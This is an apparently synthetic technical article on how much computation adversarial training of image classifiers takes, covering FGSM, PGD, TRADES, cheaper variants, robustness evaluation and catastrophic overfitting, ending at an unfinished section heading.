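# The computational cost of adversarial training, supervised and contrastive

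## Adversarial training and contrastive learning in outline

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. The idea dates from the mid-2010s and is one of the few defences that have held up against serious attempts to break them. It takes a lot of computation because the network keeps changing as it learns, so the attack has to run again on every image in every pass through the data. Researchers first developed the method for classifiers that learn from labelled images. Since about 2020 they have also combined it with contrastive learning, which trains an image encoder without labels, and this combination has usually taken even more computation.

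### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it looks almost the same as one the network classifies correctly. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County show a typical case. A classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005 is added, the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person cannot see the difference. The noise looks like static, but an algorithm computed it to mislead the classifier.

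*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the unit's output by $\varepsilon m n$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $n$ is 3,072. With $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, the output rises by about $96m$, although each input moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel.

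The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attack may make to any pixel, so a perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the budget is usually 8/255, meaning each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 levels. This limit is only a rough stand-in for "invisible to a person". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to notice but can exceed the limit. The textbook defends a fixed budget on practical grounds, since studies that use different budgets cannot be compared.

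### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over images $x$ with labels $y$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) placed a worst case inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

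The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimisation trains the network by adjusting the weights until that worst-case loss is low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate the solution with a few gradient steps and then update the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training image.

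The justification for this shortcut is empirical. Danskin's theorem guarantees that a weight update computed at the true worst case also lowers the min-max objective, but real networks don't meet its conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. When they attacked single images from 100,000 random starting points each, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The loss also levelled off after a small number of attack steps, which is the main reason to hope that a short attack is enough.

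Adversarial training's protection depends on the gradient computation used to construct the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested random noise as a substitute on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

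### FGSM and PGD-K, step by step

Both standard attacks use the same forward and backward passes as training. The forward pass computes the prediction and the loss. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each weight or, for an attack, with each pixel.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

1. Run the network forward on the clean image $x$ and compute the loss.
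2. Run it backward to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, **at the clean image**: $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$.
3. Move every pixel by the full budget in the direction of the sign of its gradient, $x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and clip the result to valid pixel values.

PGD-K (projected gradient descent with $K$ steps) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

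1. Start from a random point within the budget, $x^0 = x + u$ with $\|u\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.
2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient **at the current point**: $g^t = \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ and project back: $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)\big)$. Here $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range.
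4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ steps, and use $x^K$.

Either way, training then needs one more forward and backward pass, on the altered image, to compute the gradient with respect to the weights.

The PGD formula printed in the original paper by Mądry and colleagues has the gradient at $x$. Implementations should take it at $x^t$, as in the textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues. If the gradient were fixed at $x$, every step would point the same way, and the attack would be little more than FGSM with a random start.

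For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8 levels. Seven such steps can move a pixel 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget. They saw no point in restarting the attack several times on the same batch, because each image gets a new random start each time it reappears in training.

### Contrastive learning

The methods described so far use the label $y$ to compute the loss, and therefore the attack. Contrastive learning trains without labels. The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

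SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two augmented views of each, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. An encoder $f$, usually a ResNet (a common type of image network), turns each view into a vector $h$. A small network on top of it, the projection head $g$, turns $h$ into a second vector $z$, and the loss applies to $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

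where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, $k$ runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar views. The full loss averages this over all pairs, in both orders. Lowering it pulls the two views of one image together and pushes the views of all other images away.

The formula acts as a classification loss in which the network must identify which of the other $2N-1$ views comes from the same picture as a given view. The augmentation step creates the pairs, so nobody has to label them. The task must be hard enough for the network to learn something from it. With cropping alone, a network can often match two views by their colours, so Chen and colleagues treat colour distortion as essential. They also found that contrastive learning gains more than supervised learning from large batches and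 long training, which matters a good deal once an attack multiplies the computation. After training, one discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

Adversarial contrastive learning keeps the min-max structure but uses a contrastive loss. Because there are no labels, *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) formulates the inner problem as a search for perturbations of the views that maximise this loss. The attack moves a view away from its partner and towards views of other images. This objective only loosely matches the eventual task, because some of those other images show the same kind of object, and a perturbation that confuses two photographs of cats does no harm to a cat detector. Luo and colleagues describe this as a gap between distinguishing individual images, which the encoder is trained to do, and distinguishing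 classes, which the test measures. The encoder also cannot predict classes until someone adds a classifier, so its measured robustness depends partly on the fine-tuning that follows.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attack may alter each image within the budget. The two can differ greatly. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255.

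Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. An attack can fail on an image because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack was too weak to find one, and the score counts both cases as successes for the network. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and at a budget of 8/255 it scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

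The gap can be larger than ten points when a network, by design or by accident, spoils the gradients that attacks rely on. Even a long PGD run then fails to find adversarial examples, although many exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks designed to get around the spoiled gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not depend on the effect.

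Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, or an attack that still fails when the budget is unlimited. These signs are worth checking for, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that checking for them does not catch every case.

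AutoAttack is the usual remedy. Croce and Hein (2020) presented it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the usual classification loss
- the same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction
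- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and searches at random

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The variety matters because each attack has weaknesses. For example, when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and the first attack stops making progress. One such network had an accuracy of 79.67% under that attack alone and 40.22% under the full ensemble.

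Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00%. Mądry's network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. A PGD-20 figure is therefore usually slightly too high for plain adversarial training, but may be worthless for an unfamiliar method.

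AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. Its inventors call it a minimal test, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who use it to rank models on the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, invite attacks tailored to individual models whose robustness it may overestimate. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that the test is unrealistically strong, because at 8/255 even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's changes almost every time. That is a fair point about real attackers, but it matters less when comparing training methods, which needs a common and demanding yardstick. Researchers have kept using AutoAttack for that purpose, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

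### Units of cost

The unit of computation here is the pass, which is one forward and one backward run of the network on one image or one augmented view. Each attack step and each weight update takes one pass. The two compute different gradients, but Shafahi and colleagues note that they require about the same amount of computation, so PGD-K training takes roughly $K+1$ passes per image where standard training takes one. The total for a run is the number of passes per image times the number of images times the number of epochs, where an epoch is one sweep through the training set.

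Counting passes has the advantage of not depending on the hardware, but it does not account for the size of the network, and a pass through a large model takes far longer than a pass through a small one. Published training times are in hours or GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. These times reflect the size of the network and the efficiency of the code, but they are comparable only between similar processors.

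In these units, the question is how many passes and GPU-hours training takes to reach a given robust accuracy under a named attack and budget, and how much those numbers change when there are no labels.

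## Estimating the cost against standard training

The compute that adversarial training needs relative to standard training depends mainly on the number of attack steps per image and the number of epochs. Estimates from these two numbers are usually within about a factor of two of the measured time. Published ratios range from about 2 to nearly 100, largely because papers use different baselines.

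### Counting the passes

Standard training takes one pass per image. PGD-K training takes $K+1$, one for each attack step and one for the weight update, and FGSM training takes two.

For a training set of $N$ images and a run of $E$ epochs,

$$\text{total passes} = N \times E \times (K+1).$$

A standard run of $E_0$ epochs on the same images takes $N \times E_0$ passes, so adversarial training takes $(K+1)\,E/E_0$ times as many. People often quote this factor as $K+1$, which is right only when both runs have the same number of epochs.

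The count also somewhat overstates the compute an attack needs. In training, a backward run carries the gradient back through the layers towards the input and computes the gradient for each layer's weights. Each of these takes about as much arithmetic as a forward run, so a training pass takes about as much as three forward runs. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes only about as much as two. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count compute this way in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses the same accounting for language models, with about four operations per parameter per token for an attack step, compared with the usual estimate of six for a training pass.

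By this count, an attack step takes two thirds as much compute as a training pass, so PGD-K training takes $1 + 2K/3$ times as much as standard training. For PGD-10, that is 7.7 times instead of 11. Only implementations that compute the pixel gradients alone during the attack get this saving, and not all do. $K+1$ is therefore a reasonable cautious estimate, and $1 + 2K/3$ a reasonable optimistic one.

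### The TRADES loss

Many adversarial training runs use TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has one term for accuracy on the clean image and another that penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean and the adversarial image:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The weight update now needs one pass on each image, clean and adversarial. The attack also needs an extra forward run to compute the clean prediction, since it pushes the adversarial prediction away from it. TRADES with $K$ steps therefore takes $K+2$ passes and one extra forward run.

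Bartoldson and colleagues break down the cost for ten steps in units of one forward run:

- 20 for the ten attack steps
- 1 for the clean prediction that the attack uses
- 2 for the forward runs on the clean and adversarial images in the loss
- 4 for the backward run through both

The total is 27, against 3 for standard training, so one training iteration takes nine times as much computation. PyTorch's operation counter gave the same total. Plain PGD-10 comes to 23, so switching to TRADES adds about 17%. Reusing the clean prediction in the loss would save one forward run.

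### A worked example

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At 100 epochs for every method, the counts are as follows.

| Training | Passes per image | Total passes | Total if an attack step costs two thirds of a pass | Ratio to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 5 million | 5 million | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 10 million | 8.3 million | 1.7 to 2 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 55 million | 38 million | 7.7 to 11 |
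| TRADES, 10 steps | 12.3 | 62 million | 45 million | 9 to 12.3 |

The ratio changes a good deal when the two runs last for different numbers of epochs. Suppose the standard run lasts 200 epochs, or 10 million passes. An FGSM run of 30 epochs then takes 3 million passes, less than a third of the standard run. A PGD-10 run of 100 epochs takes 5.5 times as many passes as the standard run, instead of the 11 times it would take at equal length. If the standard run stops after 50 epochs and the PGD-10 run lasts 200, the ratio rises to 44, even though the attack is the same. Any quoted ratio should therefore come with the number of epochs in each run. These ratios don't measure whether such short or long runs reach a useful robust accuracy.

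### Measured times at equal epochs

Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for standard training of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9. The rule predicts 8, and the optimistic count gives 5.7. Their figures for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, allow a closer check because they include two attack lengths. Standard training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 took 2,053 and PGD-7 took 5,157. Training time rose linearly by about 621 minutes per attack step, so each step took about 77% as long as a standard pass.

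A smaller network gave a lower figure. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) timed PGD training on MNIST with an RTX 3090 and a batch size of 30. An epoch with $K$ attack steps took about $5.4 + 2.65K$ seconds, so each step took about half as long as a standard pass, and 40 steps made the epoch about 20 times as long, instead of the 41 times expected if each step took a full pass. Half a pass is less than the arithmetic alone would suggest, probably because a good part of the 5.4 seconds went on work that attack steps don't repeat, such as loading images and updating weights. This work takes up a larger share of the time when the network is small.

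*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares TRADES with standard training on a single V100. A wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 took 3 hours 9 minutes with standard training and 35 hours 25 minutes with TRADES, a ratio of 11.2, which falls between the two counts for ten steps. Both times include an evaluation attack after training, which makes the training times uncertain by about half an hour. On MNIST the ratio is only 7, but the evaluation may account for much of the standard run's 16 minutes.

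The rule can also be used to check published figures. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that an epoch with a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D takes 19.25 seconds with standard training and 123.85 seconds with adversarial training, a ratio of 6.4, and mentions 20 attack steps. By the rule, the forward passes for 20 steps should alone take 6.7 times as long as standard training, which is already more than the reported ratio. Either much of the standard epoch's time went to something other than the network's arithmetic, or the timed attack had fewer than 20 steps.

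Because training time grows linearly with $K$, two short trial runs are enough to estimate how long the full run will take. One run is a standard epoch and the other is an epoch with a few attack steps, both using the same machine and code as the full run. The difference between their times, divided by the number of attack steps, is the time each step adds to an epoch.

### Why eight GPUs seemed to shrink the ratio

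Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs, with and without a seven-step attack. Their attacks limited the total (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, which does not affect the number of passes. They found that adversarial training took about seven times as long as standard training on two V100 GPUs, but only about twice as long on eight.

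The second comparison is uneven because it sets adversarial training on eight GPUs against standard training on two. When both use eight GPUs, the ratio is 4.3.

| CIFAR-10, 150 epochs | 2 GPUs | 8 GPUs | GPU-hours, 2 GPUs | GPU-hours, 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2 h | 0.7 h | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| PGD-7 | 9.1 h | 3.0 h | 18.2 | 24.0 |
| Ratio | about 7.5 | 4.3 | about 7.5 | 4.3 |

The ratio fell from 7.5 to 4.3 because going from two processors to eight made standard training only 1.7 times faster, while PGD-7 became three times faster. This did not save computation, since adversarial training used more GPU-hours on eight processors than on two.

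The likely reason is that adversarial training does more computation between updates. Goodwin and colleagues kept the total batch at 256 images, so each of the eight GPUs handled only 32. The GPUs have to exchange weight gradients at every update, and in standard training they do so little computation between exchanges that the delay takes up a larger share of the run. An attack adds seven rounds of computation on each GPU's own images, none of which requires an exchange. Extra GPUs are therefore a good way to finish an adversarial run sooner, but they raise the total cost for anyone who pays by the GPU-hour.

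### Where "close to 100 times" comes from

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, write that adversarial training can take close to 100 times as long as standard training. That figure comes from MNIST, where adversarial training with a 40-step attack took 3,933 seconds and standard training took 39.7 seconds. On CIFAR-10, with a ten-step attack and a wide ResNet on an RTX 2080 Ti, adversarial training took 2,027 minutes and standard training took 55 minutes, a ratio of 37. The rule that a K-step attack multiplies training time by K + 1 would give ratios of 41 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10.

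The time for each adversarial run was split into generating attacks and updating weights, and the attacks accounted for most of the extra time over standard training.

| | Standard run | Weight updates in adversarial run | Attacks in adversarial run | Updates ÷ standard run | Whole run ÷ updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-40 | 39.7 s | 210 s | 3,723 s | 5.3 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | 55 min | 214 min | 1,813 min | 3.9 | 9.5 |

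An epoch of weight updates should take about as long as an epoch of standard training. Here the updates alone took four to five times as long as the entire standard run, so the adversarial runs almost certainly had several times as many epochs, which fits a comparison of time until the model converges. The "100 times" is then roughly five times as many epochs, each taking 19 times as long. The 19 is close to the 20 that Johnson and Rim measured for 40 steps on the same dataset, and the 9.5 for CIFAR-10 lies between the two estimates for ten steps.

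The measurement is consistent with the rule, but it is of a different quantity, time to convergence. That is the right quantity for comparing how long a robust model and an ordinary one take to train, but it depends heavily on when each run stops. A standard MNIST classifier that trains in 40 seconds is also an easy baseline to exceed.

### What the count leaves out

Plain PGD needs little extra memory, because its steps run in sequence and the software can discard each step's intermediate results before the next begins. TRADES keeps those results for the clean and adversarial images at the same time, which roughly doubles the memory they use at a given batch size. Other additions can also increase memory use more than training time. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds features from an image-generating network to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10,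 this lengthens training by only about 4%, because the attack's repeated passes take up most of the time, but it uses about 1 GB more memory on each GPU.

Training loads each image once per epoch, no matter how many steps the attack takes. If loading is the bottleneck in standard training, adversarial training will increase the running time by less than the rule predicts.

Goodwin and colleagues estimated that larger batches shorten the whole run on one GPU because the attack runs fewer times per epoch, although the gain levels off. But a new batch size may need a new learning rate, and finding one takes trial runs. Numerical precision changes the speed of a pass but not the number of passes, so comparing a 16-bit adversarial run with a 32-bit standard run will understate how much longer adversarial training takes.

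Evaluation can take a surprising amount of compute. PGD-20 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 200,000 passes, the same number as four epochs of standard training. Running it after every epoch of PGD-10 training adds about 36% to the number of passes. With ten random restarts, which Goodwin and colleagues used for their final tests, one evaluation at one perturbation budget takes 2 million passes, or 40 standard epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues tracked their many runs with a 40-step PGD attack because AutoAttack takes significantly more compute. They accepted that this attack overestimated robust accuracy by about one point.

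The largest omission from a compute estimate is usually the training runs that are not reported in the results. Johnson and Rim replace the attack with a penalty, and their training takes 12.7 seconds per epoch, less than with three-step PGD. However, they picked their final model from 25 random starts of up to 70 epochs each. One start takes about 15 minutes, so all 25 take about six hours. Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs for their study, after a preliminary search for learning rates and batch sizes.

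Some adversarial training runs fail. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained several networks with TRADES on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. One network reached 75% clean accuracy. Two others scored exactly 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, with every random seed, which suggests that they gave the same answer for every image. A failed run uses as much compute as a successful one unless someone stops it early, so a compute budget for a new dataset should allow for several complete runs.

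### What the extra computation buys

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy from near zero to a useful level and usually lowers clean accuracy. The figures below compare standard and adversarial training of the same type of network. The CIFAR results come from Shafahi and colleagues, and the medical results, including those on TissueMNIST, come from Teymourian and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack in the test |
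|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | PGD-20, 8/255 |
| | PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 78.84% | 0.00% | PGD-20 |
| | PGD-2 | 67.94% | 17.08% | |
| | PGD-7 | 59.87% | 22.76% | |
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.20% | 0.47% | AutoAttack |
| | PGD-10 | 77.62% | 50.70% | |
| TissueMNIST | Standard | 70.54% | 0.00% | AutoAttack |
| | PGD-10 | 57.75% | 48.56% | |

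On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers the network's clean accuracy by about 8 points and raises its robust accuracy by 46, but takes seven times as long as standard training. The tradeoff is much worse on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy falls by 19 points and robust accuracy rises by 23. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changes. Johnson and Rim measured 99.48% with standard training and 99.46% with PGD-40, a difference of two test images. The loss of clean accuracy seems to depend on how hard the task is, so figures from an easy dataset are a poor guide to a difficult one.

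More attack steps bring diminishing returns. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Zheng and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from three to ten raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 41.38% to 47.07%, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, while training time rose from 785 to 2,027 minutes.

The loss of clean accuracy isn't fixed either. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a far larger network, hundreds of millions of synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training, so narrowing the gap this way takes a lot of computation.

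All of this extra computation happens during training. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its structure, so the finished classifier still needs one ordinary forward pass per image. Some methods add parts during training that can be removed afterwards. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes one that has 0.05% more parameters in training and none extra afterwards. Classifying an image does take more computation when someone picks a bigger network for robustness. That choice can be wasteful. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best CIFAR-10 model by one point under AutoAttack with a network a third of its size, using the same amount of training computation.

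## Cutting the cost of the attack in supervised training

In PGD-10 training, ten of the eleven passes on each image go to the attack. Researchers have reduced that share by taking the attack's gradients from passes that training makes anyway, or by using fewer attack steps. Together with shorter training schedules, these savings have cut a CIFAR-10 run from more than three days to minutes. But a network that trains against an attack with very few steps can lose all its robustness partway through a run while the training loss still looks normal. Much of the work since 2020 has gone into preventing this.

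### Replaying each batch

If the backward run of a weight update continues one layer further, to the input, it also gives the gradient for the pixels, at almost no cost. Shafahi and colleagues built "free" adversarial training on this:

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch of images.
2. Run the network forward and backward once, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
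3. Update the weights, and move $\delta$ by the full budget along the sign of the pixel gradient, clipping the result to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ updates, then move to the next batch and start from the $\delta$ left over from this one.

With the replays, only the first of the $m$ updates on an image uses a perturbation computed for a different image, whereas without them every update would. A sweep through the data takes $m$ passes per image, but Shafahi and colleagues make only $1/m$ as many sweeps as a standard run, so the total number of passes is the same.

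On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, free training with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes, about as long as standard training and a seventh as long as PGD-7. Its accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 46.82%, one point higher than PGD-7's, and its clean accuracy was about one point lower. On CIFAR-100 it was more accurate than PGD-7 by about two points on clean images and three under attack.

The number of replays, $m$, sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With $m = 2$ the CIFAR-10 network scored 91.45% on clean images and 33.92% under PGD-20, and with $m = 10$ it scored 83.94% and 46.31%. Heavy replay lowers clean accuracy even when training includes no attack, because the network makes fewer separate passes over the data.

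### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training works when plain FGSM training had failed. A perturbation left over from other images is not an especially good place to start an attack. They suspected that it helps simply because it isn't zero, and that a random start would do as well. Their method, FGSM-RS, has four steps:

1. Draw a random perturbation, uniformly within the budget.
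2. Compute the pixel gradient at that point.
3. Take one step of 1.25 times the budget along its sign, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the altered image.

This takes two passes per image. Wong and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with several starting perturbations and step sizes. They then attacked the trained networks with PGD-50, using ten random starts and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

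| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7, 40 epochs | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Adding the random start raised robustness from zero to nearly the level of free training. The method is also sensitive to the step size, since a step of 16/255 brought robust accuracy back to zero.

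Accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so Wong and colleagues also checked two small MNIST networks with an exact solver. At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of the FGSM-RS network's test predictions robust and 96.7% of the PGD network's. On this easy dataset, then, the robustness from single-step training is not an artefact of weak testing.

### From 80 hours to 6 minutes

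Wong and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 training from about 80 hours to 6 minutes. They reran the older code on an RTX 2080 Ti, and the figures below all come from that card. For comparison, Shafahi and colleagues report about four days for the original PGD-7 recipe on an older Titan X.

| Run | Network | Epochs | Total passes | Time | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original recipe | Wide ResNet | 205 | 82 million | 83 h | 45.8%, PGD-20 |
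| Free, $m = 8$, original recipe | Wide ResNet | 205 | 10 million | 11 h | 46.3%, PGD-20 with 10 restarts |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | ResNet-18 | 10 | 4 million | 17.5 min | 45%, PGD-50 with 10 restarts |
| Free, $m = 8$, fast recipe | ResNet-18 | 80 | 4 million | 17.4 min | 45%, same attack |
| FGSM-RS, fast recipe | ResNet-18 | 15 | 1.5 million | 6.3 min | 45%, same attack |

(For free training, the epochs count each replay as a separate use of the image.)

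Most of this 780-fold fall came from general changes to training, which made PGD-7 itself 284 times faster. It needed about 20 times fewer epochs because the learning rate rose and then fell once over the run, and each epoch ran 14 times faster on a smaller network with 16-bit arithmetic. Replacing the seven attack steps with one made training a further 2.8 times faster, cutting it from 17.5 minutes to 6.3. This roughly matches the drop in passes, from 4 million to 1.5 million.

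The 45% target also favours FGSM-RS, the faster attack, because training with it for longer doesn't give the robustness that PGD-7 can reach. FGSM-RS gained little from longer training and was at 46% after 30 epochs (12 minutes), while PGD-7 reached nearly 51% after 40 epochs (69 minutes).

### Stopping attacks early and attacking fewer images

A multi-step attack also needs less computation if it skips steps that have little effect. Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops the attack on each image soon after the network misclassifies it. If the attack takes $\bar{K}$ steps on average, training takes $\bar{K} + 1$ passes.

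Suppose a network classifies 80% of clean images correctly and 50% after ten attack steps. Half the images need all ten steps, a fifth need none, and if the rest take three each, the average is 5.9. Training then takes about 7 passes per image instead of 11. The saving shrinks as the network becomes more robust, because more images need all ten steps. It disappears if the code keeps already misclassified images in the batch, since the processor still processes them at every step.

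The weaker examples probably make the trained model less robust. Teymourian and colleagues compared short and long attacks on CIFAR-10, though they did not test early stopping. A small ResNet trained with PGD-2 reached 83.78% clean accuracy and 42.30% under AutoAttack, against 79.37% and 46.15% when trained with PGD-10.

Another option is to attack only a fraction $q$ of the images and train on the others unaltered, which takes $1 + qK$ passes. Attacking and training on only that fraction, and dropping the rest, takes $q(K+1)$. Choosing the images by their current loss adds a forward run on each candidate, unless the code reuses old losses. A short attack on every image can save as much computation and needs no selection rule. For example, PGD-2 on every image takes 3 passes, the same as a ten-step attack on a fifth of the images with the rest left unaltered.

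| Method | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 |
| Free training | $m$ per sweep, with $1/m$ as many sweeps |
| FGSM-RS, N-FGSM, SORA | 2 |
| PGD-2 | 3 |
| PGD-10, halted early | about 7 in the example above |
| PGD-10 on a fraction $q$ of images | $1 + 10q$ |
| PGD-10 | 11 |

### Catastrophic overfitting in the training curves

The zeros in the table of starts and step sizes are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under a multi-step attack falls to nearly zero within an epoch or two and rarely recovers. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, stays high or rises above clean accuracy, so the failure doesn't show in the training loss.

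In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked catastrophic overfitting by saving a ResNet-18's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Saving a checkpoint every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch.

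Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 when the two agree. It dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall, giving a short warning. None of the statistics Pan computed once per epoch gave a reliable warning.

A weak multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 climbed to 86% while PGD-10 was fooling the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by only 6/255, and the collapsed network resisted short attacks without being robust.

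### Why the collapse happens

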